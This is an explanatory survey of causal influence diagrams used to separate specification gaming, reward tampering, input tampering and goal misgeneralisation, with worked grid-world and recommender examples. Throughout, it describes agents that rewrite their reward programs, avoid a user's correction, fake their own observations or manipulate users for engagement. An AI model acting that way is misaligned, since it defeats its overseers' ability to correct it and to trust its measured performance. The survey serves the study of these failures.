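# Causal Diagrams of Alignment Failure: Separating the Designer's Objective, the Reward Signal and the Learned Goal

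## The designer's objective, the reward signal and the learned goal in causal terms

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for what an agent can observe, what it chooses, what happens as a result and what it gains, and its arrows run from causes to effects. Decision analysts have drawn similar graphs since the 1970s to help people choose well. Since 2019, researchers in AI safety have used them to predict, from the structure of a training set-up, what a machine optimised in that set-up would have reason to do. Much of this work concerns machines that score well on the measure their designers gave them but fail at the job the designers intended.

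The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. People use "the agent's objective" loosely here to mean any of three things. The first is what the designer wants, which may exist only in the designer's head. The second is the reward, which a program, human rater or learned model computes. The third is whatever the finished policy, the rule by which the agent picks its actions, turns out to pursue.

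### How they come apart, and the names for it

A designer can write down the wrong objective. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it.

An agent can also interfere with the reward signal. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which the distance between two blocks along one axis encodes the current reward. The blocks are in the same space as the agent, so an agent whose task is, for example, to collect apples can change the reward signal by pushing a block without collecting any.

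Finally, an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the video game CoinRun, where the only reward was 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

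Four labels cover these cases, and authors do not use them uniformly. Specification gaming, in its narrow sense, means getting high reward in unintended ways without changing the process that computes the reward. The Lego arm is a clear example, since the program measured exactly what its designers had built it to measure. Reward tampering means getting high reward by inappropriately influencing that process. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) includes in the reward process the implemented reward function (the program or model that turns information about the world into a number), the mechanism that collects its inputs, and any means by which a user updates it. The word "inappropriately" is needed because an agent that asks its user for a correction also influences the process.

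Everitt, Hutter and colleagues exclude gaming from their definition of reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues use "specification gaming" more broadly and list avoiding reward tampering among the challenges in solving it. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) gives a practical reason for the narrower usage when discussing wireheading, an older word for manipulating the measurement of reward. It argues that gaming requires a better-written objective, while wireheading requires a system in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it.

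Reward hacking is the umbrella term for obtaining unintended reward by any route. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applies it to two different failures of a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for not seeing any mess can close its eyes, which cuts off the information its reward depends on. A robot rewarded according to how much bleach it uses can pour bleach down the drain, which exploits a bad measure without interfering with the measuring apparatus.

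*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking by comparing a true reward function with a proxy that the agent optimises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, because the proxy and the true reward never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders.

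Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), a pair of reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and therefore useless. Non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist when the set of policies is finite. The definition is conservative, as they acknowledge, because a pair counts as hackable if the two functions conflict over any pair of policies, even if training would never find those policies. It also depends only on how the two functions score policies, not on how the proxy gets its value, so it doesn't distinguish gaming from tampering. Skalse and colleagues class tampering as a special case of hacking and call the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise".

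The CoinRun failure is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions even though the training reward was correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) illustrate the competence requirement in *Goal Misgeneralization* with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they class as a capability failure. When they instead replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and kept collecting penalties that it could observe, which is goal misgeneralisation.

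Langosco and colleagues judge whether a policy has a goal by asking whether its behaviour in the new environment is more likely under a mixture of reward-maximising agents, $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$, than under a mixture of fixed, unoptimised "devices", $p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a recorded run. If the behaviour is on average more likely under the agent mixture and the reward is low, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. The method may not identify a single goal. In CoinRun, heading for the right-hand end of a level and heading for the tall wall that stands there explain much the same behaviour, and Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments before they favoured "move right". Shah and colleagues extend the definition beyond reinforcement learning and also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new setting. A learned goal here is the objective that best describes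 what the policy does, and neither account requires the policy to represent a goal internally.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) remarks that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation. As long as an agent cannot tamper with its reward signal, the goals "do the task" and "make the signal high" lead to the same behaviour. An agent that has learned the second goal will show it only when it gets a chance to tamper.

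### Variables, functions and interventions

Sorting such cases by their causes takes some machinery, and the base of it is the structural causal model. This is a set of variables, each computed by a fixed function from its causes and some random noise. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, illustrate it with a recommender system that shows a user posts. The posts $D$ affect the user's opinion $O$, and posts and opinion together affect the number of clicks $U$. To have something to calculate with, let $D$ be 1 for a political post and 0 for an apolitical one, and let $O$ be 1 if the user holds polarised opinions. The numbers below are invented for the purpose:

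- $D$ follows a fair coin toss.
- $O = 1$ if $D = 1$, or if the user was polarised already, which has probability 0.2; otherwise $O = 0$.
- $U = 1 + D + 2O$.

The coin toss and the user's prior state are the noise variables. In the formal definition, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues take from Judea Pearl's 2009 book on causality, noise variables are "exogenous" and independent of one another. All the randomness comes from them, and every other variable is a deterministic function of its parents and its own noise. The dependencies cannot form a cycle.

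An intervention changes one function and leaves the rest of the model as it is. The simplest kind, written $do(O=1)$, replaces the function for $O$ with the constant 1. This differs from observing that $O$ equals 1. Among users we observe to be polarised, five in six have just seen a political post (0.5 of all users are polarised and saw one, 0.1 are polarised and did not). If we instead make every user polarised, the share who saw a political post stays at one half, because the arrow runs from posts to opinions and changing opinions does not affect the posts. A soft intervention replaces the function with another function. For example, we might make users immune to political posts, so that $O$ depends only on their prior state.

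A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point the same way. The model has two from posts to clicks, the direct arrow $D \to U$ and the longer route $D \to O \to U$. Setting $D$ to 0 gives 1.4 clicks on average, and setting it to 1 gives 4. The direct arrow accounts for 1 of the 2.6 additional clicks, and the route through opinion accounts for 1.6. To calculate the second figure, we ask how many clicks apolitical posts would get from a user who held the opinion that political posts would have produced. The answer is 3, which is 1.6 more than the 1.4 clicks from setting $D$ to 0. Everitt, Carey and colleagues call such a quantity a nested counterfactual, and it isolates the clicks that the system gets by changing the user's opinion, which a designer would worry about here.

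If there is no directed path from one variable to another, intervening on the first cannot affect the second, whatever the functions are. If there is a path, an effect is possible, but the graph alone cannot establish it, because a function's output may not depend on all of its inputs (the immune users are an example).

### Decisions, utilities and policies

Removing the coin toss and leaving the function for $D$ unspecified turns the recommender into a decision problem. $D$ becomes a decision node, drawn as a square. Clicks become a utility node, drawn as a diamond, and opinion remains a chance node, drawn as a circle. A causal influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with its nodes marked in this way.

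Arrows into a decision are information links, usually dotted, that show what information the agent has when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. Its utility is the user's fitness, which depends on the recommendation and on how active the user is. The system observes a step count from a fitness tracker but not the activity itself, so the diagram has a dotted link from step count to recommendation and none from activity.

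A policy is the function that the agent supplies to fill the gap. Its inputs are the variables with information links into the decision, plus a private source of noise that lets the agent randomise. With the policy in place, the model is an ordinary structural causal model again, so every intervention described above is well defined. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes.

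In the invented recommender, the agent has nothing to observe, and the optimal policy is simply to always show political posts, which gets 4 clicks instead of 1.4. The designers in the *Agent Incentives* example also want clicks, but they do not want the system to manipulate opinions to get them. The graph does not represent this second preference. A utility node represents what the modeller assumes the agent maximises, so what the designer wants needs its own node if the graph is to include it.

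Even the assumption about the agent can be false. A diagram of CoinRun would have the coin's reward in the diamond, but the trained policy ran past the coin. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues liken the marked-up diagram to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which one predicts a system's behavior by treating it as having aims. These predictions are good only if one attributes the right aims to the system. Later work addresses this by adding mechanism variables, nodes that represent how another variable depends on its causes, so the graph includes the decision rule itself.

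Conventions vary slightly between papers. The 2019 paper draws utility nodes as octagons and lets them have outgoing arrows, whereas *Agent Incentives* forbids outgoing arrows from utility nodes. These arrows are useful when an agent learns from past rewards, since each reward is then both something to maximise and information for the next decision.

The tools behind these diagrams existed long before anyone applied them to trained systems. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s and present them as a replacement for unwieldy decision trees. The opening of their original paper, reprinted as *Influence Diagrams* (2005), shows that they wanted diagrams that people without mathematical training could read. Pearl argues in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives* (2005) that the early diagrams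 lacked a formal basis, and that researchers in automated reasoning therefore took up Bayesian networks instead. Pearl's later causal models added a precise account of interventions. The arrows of a traditional influence diagram need not be causal, and in 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid introduced a hybrid with structural functions. The 2019 paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues applied these ideas to the incentives of AI systems. Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe the move as an inversion, because the diagrams were once used to help a decision-maker decide and are now used to predict what an optimised system will do.

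### Rocks, diamonds and a single reward

Most theory in reinforcement learning starts from the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state from the current state and action, and a reward for each state. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use a small one as the running example of their work on tampering. An agent moves about a grid that contains rocks, diamonds and a goal area, and it pushes an object by walking into it from the neighbouring cell. At each time step $t$ the reward is

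$$R_t = \#\text{diamonds in goal area} - \#\text{rocks in goal area}.$$

An agent that gets one diamond into the goal area and leaves it there earns 1 at every step from then on. If it pushes a rock in as well, it earns 0.

The causal influence diagram of the grid covers three time steps, with round nodes for the states $S_1, S_2, S_3$, squares for the actions $A_1, A_2$ and a utility node for each reward. Each state depends on the previous state and action, each reward depends on the current state, and a dotted link runs from each state to the action taken in it. The first action can affect reward only by changing $S_2$. This state determines $R_2$ and also influences $S_3$, and so $R_3$, both directly and through $A_2$. All of these paths pass through the positions of objects on the grid, so the agent can earn reward only by moving objects, as the designer intended.

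If the programmer swaps the signs by mistake, so that rocks add to the reward and diamonds subtract from it, the result is still a valid MDP, with reward rocks minus diamonds. Its optimal agent fills the goal area with rocks, which is perfect performance by the only standard in the model. The mistake is a difference between the formula the programmer typed and the one they meant to type, and an MDP can't represent that difference because it has only one reward function. Kumar and colleagues trace the difficulty to two features of the standard framework. It assumes secure feedback, meaning that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. It also uses the same quantity to evaluate how well the agent performs the task and to provide the signal from which it learns.

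Some extensions of an MDP still do not separate the designer's objective from the reward signal. For example, the reward function can have a hidden parameter, so that the agent is unsure whether rocks or diamonds give reward and must find out from the rewards it gets. This represents the agent's ignorance about the reward, but there is still only one reward, and whatever reward the agent observes is correct by definition.

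The state can also include more of the world, such as the computer that runs the reward program. An action that rewrites the program is then an ordinary transition to a state with high reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could in principle forbid tampering once its effects show up in the state. However, the designer would have to anticipate every form of tampering, and nothing in the MDP would distinguish the tampering states from other states with low reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that tampering with a reward function "cannot be determined in a standard MDP", because identifying it requires someone to have designated part of the environment as the implemented reward function.

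An earlier step towards a remedy was to represent the true and observed rewards separately. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adds to the MDP a corruption function $C_s$ for each state $s$, which maps the true reward $\dot R(s)$ to the observed one: $\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$. Where the reward is uncorrupted, $C_s$ is the identity. In the paper's boat-racing example, the agent found it could collect points by going round in circles instead of finishing the course. The two rewards agree on most routes, but in the loop the observed reward is high while the true reward is 0.

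The corruption function expresses the gap between wanted and computed reward. But the paper models an agent that hijacks its reward channel in the same way as the boat, as a set of states in which $\hat R$ and $\dot R$ differ. The corruption function does not distinguish exploiting a badly chosen score, as the boat did, from tampering with the reward channel, because it gives the size of the discrepancy in each state and not the causal route by which the agent's action produced it. To distinguish those routes, the implemented reward function has to be a separate variable, which an action may or may not be able to affect.

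## Separate nodes for the intended reward and the computed reward

Everitt and colleagues introduced a model with this extra variable in 2019 and revised it for the journal *Synthese* in 2021. The model keeps the states, actions and transitions of an MDP but replaces the single reward function with a template $R$ that has adjustable parameters $\Theta$. Each setting of the parameters gives a different reward function. The grid of rocks and diamonds needs only two parameters, the values of a diamond and a rock in the goal area.

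### Two settings and an update rule

The diagram has one node for the setting the designer intends, $\Theta_*$, and another at each time step for the setting the reward program currently has, $\Theta_t$. Every state therefore has two rewards:

$$R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*).$$

$R_t$ is the observed reward, which the agent receives and tries to maximise. $R^*_t$ is the intended reward, which lets a modeller state how far the observed reward is from what the designer wanted. No machine has to compute $R^*_t$, and for most real tasks no machine could.

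$\Theta_*$ has no time index because the paper assumes that the intended task never changes. This is a strong assumption when the reward comes from a person whose opinions the agent can influence. Kumar and colleagues, who also separate true from observed reward, discuss an automated personal assistant whose true reward is the user's satisfaction according to the idealised preferences the user had before any manipulation. The assistant cannot shift that standard, but it is then hard to represent a user who changes their mind for good reasons, unless their idealised preferences already allowed for the change.

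The implemented setting changes over time according to the probability distribution

$$P(\Theta_{t+1} \mid \Theta_t, \Theta_*, S_t, A_t).$$

The new setting depends on the old one because a program normally stays as it is until someone changes it. It depends on $\Theta_*$ because users who know what they want can correct the program. It depends on the state and the agent's action because the computer that runs the program and the person who updates it are part of the world in which the agent acts.

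Reinforcement learning theory normally leaves out this dependence on the agent's action. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out, the theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, so the agent can get more reward only by changing the state that the mechanism evaluates. But for a general-purpose AI system, the computer that stores the rewards is inside the environment. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use the bug to set its own score.

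The designer alone chooses the first setting, $\Theta_1$. It depends on $\Theta_*$ but may capture it imperfectly, so the two can differ before the agent acts.

### The grid with a modifiable reward

In the paper's example, the grid contains one diamond, two rocks, a user and two tiles that hold the reward parameters. The observed reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t}\cdot(\#\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t}\cdot(\#\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

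The designer wants diamonds and no rocks, so the intended values are $+1$ for a diamond and $-1$ for a rock. The program's two reward parameters start with these values swapped. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the user sets both parameters to their intended values. If it steps on a parameter tile, that parameter switches between $-1$ and $+1$.

Suppose the agent pushes the diamond and both rocks into the goal area. With the initial program, it observes a reward of $-1 + 2 = 1$ at each step. If it also steps on the diamond parameter's tile, both parameters equal $+1$ and the observed reward rises to $1 + 2 = 3$. The intended reward is $1 - 2 = -1$ in both cases, because it depends only on the objects in the goal area and on $\Theta_*$.

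The agent affects the observed reward through both the positions of the objects and the program. Moving the objects without touching the program gives 1. Switching the parameter while the goal area is empty gives 0. Doing both gives 3, so the change to the program adds 2 points once the objects are in place, because the diamond's reward changes from $-1$ to $+1$.

No other combination of the two parameters gives a higher observed reward. Under the initial program the agent can get at most 2 per step, by pushing in the two rocks and leaving the diamond out. Under the corrected program it can get at most 1, from the diamond. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal agent of the standard kind will set both parameters to $+1$ and then collect rocks and diamonds.

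### What counts as tampering with the reward function

An arrow from the agent's action to $\Theta_{t+1}$ does not by itself show tampering, because an agent that walks up to the user also changes the program, as the designer hopes it will. A difference between $\Theta_t$ and $\Theta_*$ is not enough either, since the program in the example is wrong from the start.

The paper therefore adds intended-RF conditions (RF stands for reward function). The user assumes these conditions, explicitly or implicitly, and hopes that the implemented reward function will eventually match the intended one as long as they hold. They typically include that the agent does not interfere with the program's source code or with the feedback that trains it. Formally, they are a set of state-action pairs. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences that function by causing some of the conditions to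 fail.

In the grid, the conditions are that the agent does not walk around the user and does not visit the parameter tiles. The table applies these conditions to four behaviors. In each case, the agent then arranges the objects to maximize the observed reward from the program it has ended up with.

| What the agent does first | Diamond and rock parameters | What it puts in the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step | Tampering? |
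|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user | $+1$, $-1$ | the diamond | 1 | 1 | No |
| Walks around the user, leaves the tiles alone | $-1$, $+1$ | both rocks | 2 | $-2$ | Yes |
| Walks around the user, steps on the diamond tile | $+1$, $+1$ | everything | 3 | $-1$ | Yes |
| Walks around the user, steps on both tiles | $+1$, $-1$ | the diamond | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The agent that leaves the tiles alone tampers by avoiding a correction, without touching the program. Its behaviour is the worst of the four for the designer. Everitt and colleagues count preventing updates to the reward function as a form of tampering, and they connect it with corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it.

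The paper does not discuss an agent that steps on both tiles, but the definition covers this case. The agent gives the program the values the user would have given it, and then does what the designer wants. It has still tampered, because it changed the parameters by a route that the conditions exclude. This classification is reasonable, since an agent that can set its reward correctly can also set it incorrectly later. Under this definition, nobody can detect tampering just by comparing $\Theta_t$ with $\Theta_*$, even if they know both.

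The definition does not require intent, so an agent that accidentally steps onto a parameter tile has also tampered. Everitt and colleagues use a separate test on the paths of the diagram to determine whether an agent has a reason to tamper. It usually does, but one exception is when the program already gives the maximum reward in every state, so the agent has nothing to gain.

The conditions are harder to write down when the reward comes from a person, because $\Theta_t$ then includes that person's state of mind. In a 2023 post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe a rater who approves a credible-sounding summary that misses key points, and a content recommender that gets more engagement by making its user more emotional. The rater makes a mistake without changing how they judge summaries, while the recommender changes how its user responds. The post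 treats both as cases where people reward the wrong behaviour, and calls the second a kind of reward misspecification. Under the 2021 definition, the recommender has tampered if the conditions rule out influencing the user's emotions. Everitt and colleagues themselves say that social media algorithms already tamper, if they influence users' emotions to get more "likes" and their intended task is to serve useful content.

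Interference with the reward can be brief or lasting. Kumar and colleagues' simulated world stores the reward as the distance between a base block and an offset block. At each step the program resets the offset block to its correct position relative to where the base block started. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which uses these blocks in its experiments, explains that an agent that moves the offset block corrupts only the next value, while an agent that moves the base block corrupts every later one. Changing $\Theta_t$ is like moving the base block, because each setting carries over to the next step. Everitt and colleagues count tampering with either the program's code or its output as tampering with the reward function.

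### Tampering with the input

A reward program usually has no direct access to the state of the world. It works from a camera image, a GPS reading or a user's report, and an agent can interfere with these while leaving the program alone. To represent this, the paper puts an observation $O_t$ between the state and the reward and gives it a parameter of its own, $\Theta^{O}_t$:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\Theta^{O}_t), \qquad R_t = R(O_t;\Theta_t).$$

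In the full version, the reward may depend on the whole history of observations and actions. To keep the notation short, the paper also assumes that the agent and the reward program share the same observation.

In the second version of the grid, the observation covers only the four tiles above and to the right of the agent. The program gives reward according to the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. By moving one step up and one step right, the agent can push a real diamond into that area and earn 1. Some tiles alter the observation. Each time the agent steps on the diamond tile, a fake diamond covers one of the four positions in the observation and stays there wherever the agent goes. Trying to add a fifth removes all the fake diamonds.

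To get the most observed reward, the agent steps on this tile until all four positions show diamonds, then goes to the goal area. If all four positions lie inside the area, the program counts four diamonds, but the intended reward is 0 if the real diamond is still outside. The program counts the diamonds in an image the same way as before.

Everitt and colleagues define input tampering in terms of the relationship between the program's input and the task-relevant features of the state, such as where the diamonds are. Some variation in this relationship is expected and harmless, as when the agent turns its head and sees a different part of the room. The agent tampers with the input if it changes the relationship beyond its intended range.

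A footnote in the paper loosely defines the relationship by the effect that an intervention on a task-relevant feature would have on the program's input a little later. If an agent's view lies entirely inside the goal area and its lens is clean, placing a diamond in that view raises the count from 0 to 1, and removing it brings the count back to 0. With four fake diamonds on the lens, the count is 4 whether or not the real diamond is there, so the input no longer depends on what it was supposed to measure.

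The definition would fail if it used the full state of the world instead. The relationship between the full state and a camera image is roughly that the image shows whatever is in front of the camera. That relationship still holds if an agent puts a picture of a diamond in front of the lens, because the picture is part of the world and the camera records it accurately. But the relationship between the image and the positions of the real diamonds has changed. So someone has to decide which features are relevant to the task, and how much variation is acceptable, before applying the definition.

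This makes input tampering harder to check than tampering with the program. An engineer can run a reward program on any string of bits and see what it returns. But the function from the world to the program's input takes a whole state of the world as its argument, and nobody can test it on arbitrary worlds.

If the agent and the reward program share an observation, the agent has one reason not to corrupt it, which is that it needs the observation to find its way. An agent that has covered its lens with fake diamonds cannot see the rocks. Everitt and colleagues note that this reason disappears if the reward program has its own camera, because the agent can then corrupt the program's input and still see clearly.

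Later work also uses the distinction between program and input. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which studies how neural networks could learn and preserve care for others, classifies falsifying a report and hiding an observation as input tampering. To address this, it defines its training measure on the actual state of the person receiving care, so a false report alone does not raise the score.

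### Gaming leaves both parameters alone

An agent games a reward function when it goes to states that the function scores wrongly and changes neither $\Theta_t$ nor $\Theta^{O}_t$. If the first modifiable grid had no user or parameter tiles, and the program still had its values the wrong way round, the agent would push both rocks into the goal area, for an observed reward of 2 and an intended reward of $-2$. An agent that walked around the user got the same two rewards and may have moved the rocks in the same way, but without a user there is no correction to avoid. The agent's choices affect the reward only through the positions of the rocks. The two rewards differ because the designer made a mistake in writing the program, before the agent took its first action. The arrow between $\Theta_*$ and $\Theta_1$ represents this mistake.

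A recording of the agent's moves and rewards may not be enough to distinguish gaming from tampering. We also need to know what would have happened to the program if the agent had behaved differently. We can answer that kind of question with a causal model but not with an MDP.

Everitt and colleagues are not quite consistent about where input tampering belongs. They exclude gaming from reward tampering in their introduction, but later describe input tampering as "a specific variety of gaming". Either description can fit the fake diamonds, depending on what the model contains. If it contains only the reward program, the agent has found an input with an undeservedly high score, as any gaming agent does. If it also contains $\Theta^{O}_t$, it shows that the agent changed how the input relates to the diamonds. If gaming is defined narrowly, as leaving the reward process unchanged, the fake diamonds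 count as tampering, because the mechanism that collects the inputs is part of that process.

The paper covers only tampering. Its recommended designs remove the agent's reasons to tamper but leave open the problem of "specifying a good reward function in the first place". An agent with no interest in changing its reward program will still fill the goal area with rocks if the program rewards rocks and nobody corrects it. The paper also focuses on agents that learn while deployed in the same environment that computes their rewards, and leaves the details of other training schemes to later work.

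The model also has no node for the learned goal. Everitt and colleagues say they focus solely on outer alignment, which concerns whether the training process rewards the right thing. They assume that the agent in their diagrams maximises observed reward. The model therefore does not cover the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin even though its reward was correct.

### Two earlier models

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) separates the true reward from the observed reward, but joins them with a single corruption function. It examines how well an agent can do if it sees only the observed reward. Its "no free lunch" theorem gives a discouraging answer when any true reward function and any corruption function are possible.

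The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. If the true reward in state $s$ is $\dot R(s)$, on a scale from 0 to 1, the mirror world has true reward $1 - \dot R(s)$ and a corruption function $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$. The observed reward is the same in both:

$$C^-_s\big(1-\dot R(s)\big) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

The agent therefore has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so no policy can do well in both. If regret is the shortfall in true reward compared with an agent that knew which world it was in, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

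The paper's example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 (an invented figure) for baking cakes. The true rewards might be 0 for the shower and 0.8 for the cakes, or 1 for the shower and 0.2 for the cakes. The robot cannot tell which from its observations.

To get any positive results, the 2017 paper has to assume that the designers have made some states safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most a given number of other states are corrupt. It rejects the more obvious assumption that true and observed reward never differ by much, because all of its examples violate it. The intended-RF conditions play a similar role to the safe states in the later model, since they also record what the designers are willing to vouch for. But the reward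 is correct in a safe state, whereas the intended-RF conditions can hold while the program is still wrong, as in the grid before the agent reaches the user. The later model also has the arrow from $\Theta_*$ to $\Theta_{t+1}$, which can let the agent tell mirror worlds apart, because a user with opposite wishes would make the opposite correction.

*The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) replaced the corruption function with a causal graph. The first version of the 2021 paper superseded the 2018 report, but the report covers more kinds of failure. In its simplest graph, a human with a true utility function writes a reward function before the agent starts. This function, which may change later, turns the agent's observation into a reward signal. The agent's action should affect only the state. Red arrows from the action to the reward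 function, the observation and the reward signal represent the unintended ways for the agent to get reward.

Everitt and Hutter then go through the graph node by node. For each function they ask whether the designer could have misspecified it, whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent or some other cause could modify it. For each signal they ask whether it could be misleading and whether anything could modify it inappropriately. Their examples, most of them hypothetical, include the following.

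| Part of the graph | Wrong or misleading without any modification | Modified by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Usually the result of a misspecified reward function | A system administration program finds the variable that holds its reward and raises it |
| Reward function | An agent playing RoadRunner gets itself killed at the end of the first level to avoid the harder second one | An agent writes its own software update, with a reward function that always returns the maximum |
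| Observation | A vacuum cleaner with rewards for not seeing dirt points its sensors at clean parts of the room | A surveillance agent with rewards for low crime short-circuits its cameras |

The report also defines an overall measure of misalignment, the expected absolute difference between the agent's utility and the human's after rescaling both to the same mean and variance. Everitt and Hutter prove that the agent's value to the human is at least its success by its own standard minus this misalignment. The measure does not depend on where the difference comes from, so it doesn't distinguish a badly written reward function from a hijacked one, as the questions about individual nodes do.

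The 2021 paper kept the column of modifications and mostly set aside the other one. At least one example changed category. Everitt and Hutter describe a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have reached its destination, and they class this as a misspecified observation function. The 2021 paper lists the same car under input tampering. That label fits the paper's definition if the car does something that triggers the fault, because the car then changes how the receiver's reading relates to its position. If the receiver has always misreported certain places and the car simply drives to one of them, that relationship hasn't changed and the car is gaming its reward. The description fits either reading. The vacuum cleaner example is similarly unclear, because pointing a sensor in a new direction is a normal part of cleaning a room. Whether the robot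 has tampered depends on whether the designer's intended range of variation includes pointing the sensor away from the dirt.

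## Incentive criteria that read gaming and tampering off the graph

Whether an agent has a reason to tamper with its reward depends on what tampering would gain it. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) shows how to check this with a causal influence diagram, using four concepts. Value of information and response incentives concern what an agent uses when it decides, while value of control and instrumental control incentives concern what it could gain by influencing things. Each has a formal definition, which requires the model's functions and probabilities, and a graphical criterion, which requires only the arrows.

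The paper's diagram of the content recommender has five nodes. A user's original opinion $B$ affects the system's model of that user, $M$, and the system sees only $M$ when it chooses a post $D$. The original opinion and the post together determine the influenced opinion $O$. The post and the influenced opinion determine whether the user clicks, $U$. The following numbers are invented:

- Half of the users start out moderate, and half are indifferent to politics.
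- The model $M$ is a label, "moderate" or "indifferent", which is right for 90% of each group.
- A political post polarises 80% of moderates and does nothing to the indifferent. An apolitical post changes nobody's opinion.
- An apolitical post gets clicks from 50% of users, whatever their opinion. A political post gets clicks from 90% of polarised users, 30% of moderates and 10% of the indifferent.

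Of every 1,000 users labeled "moderate", 712 would click on a political post and 500 on an apolitical one. Of every 1,000 labeled "indifferent", 168 would click on a political post and 500 on an apolitical one. The optimal policy therefore shows political posts to users labeled "moderate" and apolitical posts to everyone else, which gets 606 clicks per 1,000 users.

### Value of information

The value of information of a variable is how much an agent's best achievable expected utility rises when it can observe that variable. Without the label, the recommender does best by showing everyone apolitical posts, which gets 500 clicks per 1,000 users. With the label it gets 606, so the label is worth 106 clicks. If it could also see each user's original opinion, it would get 640, so the original opinion is worth another 34.

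Formally, let $\mathcal{V}^*$ be the maximum expected utility over all policies. A variable $X$ has value of information if

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\text{model without the link } X \to D) < \mathcal{V}^*(\text{model with the link } X \to D).$$

The definition covers only variables that the decision does not affect, because a link from anything further downstream would create a cycle.

The graphical criterion uses d-separation, a rule for working out from the arrows whether one variable can carry information about another once we know the values of a set $Z$ of other variables. We look at every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. $Z$ blocks a path if either of these holds:

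- Some variable $W$ from $Z$ lies on the path, as the middle of a chain ($P \to W \to Q$) or of a fork ($P \leftarrow W \to Q$).
- Two arrows on the path meet head to head at some $W$, which is then called a collider ($P \to W \leftarrow Q$), and $Z$ includes neither $W$ nor anything downstream of it.

If $Z$ blocks every path, it d-separates the two variables, and they are independent given $Z$ whatever the functions in the model are. Colliders work the opposite way from chains and forks, because knowing a common effect links its causes. Suppose a bell rings whenever two fair coins land the same way up. Seeing one coin normally gives us no information about the other, but once we know that the bell rang, we can work out either coin from the other.

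Write $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ for the variables that the agent observes and $\mathbf{U}^D$ for the utility nodes that its decision can affect. An observation $X$ is nonrequisite if

$$X \perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid \big(\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}\big) \setminus \{X\},$$

which means that the decision and the other observations d-separate it from the utility. The theorem says that a graph admits value of information for $X$ if and only if $X$ is requisite once we add the link $X \to D$.

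In the recommender, the path $M \leftarrow B \to O \to U$ is open, so the label can be useful. Letting the system observe $B$ as well blocks this path. The label is then nonrequisite, so no choice of parameters can make it useful.

Everitt and colleagues prove that each of their criteria is sound and complete. Soundness means that if a criterion excludes an incentive, no model with that graph has it, whatever the model's functions and probabilities. Completeness means that if a criterion does not exclude an incentive, at least one model with that graph has it, so no test based on the arrows alone could correctly exclude more. A graph "admits" an incentive if some model with that graph has it.

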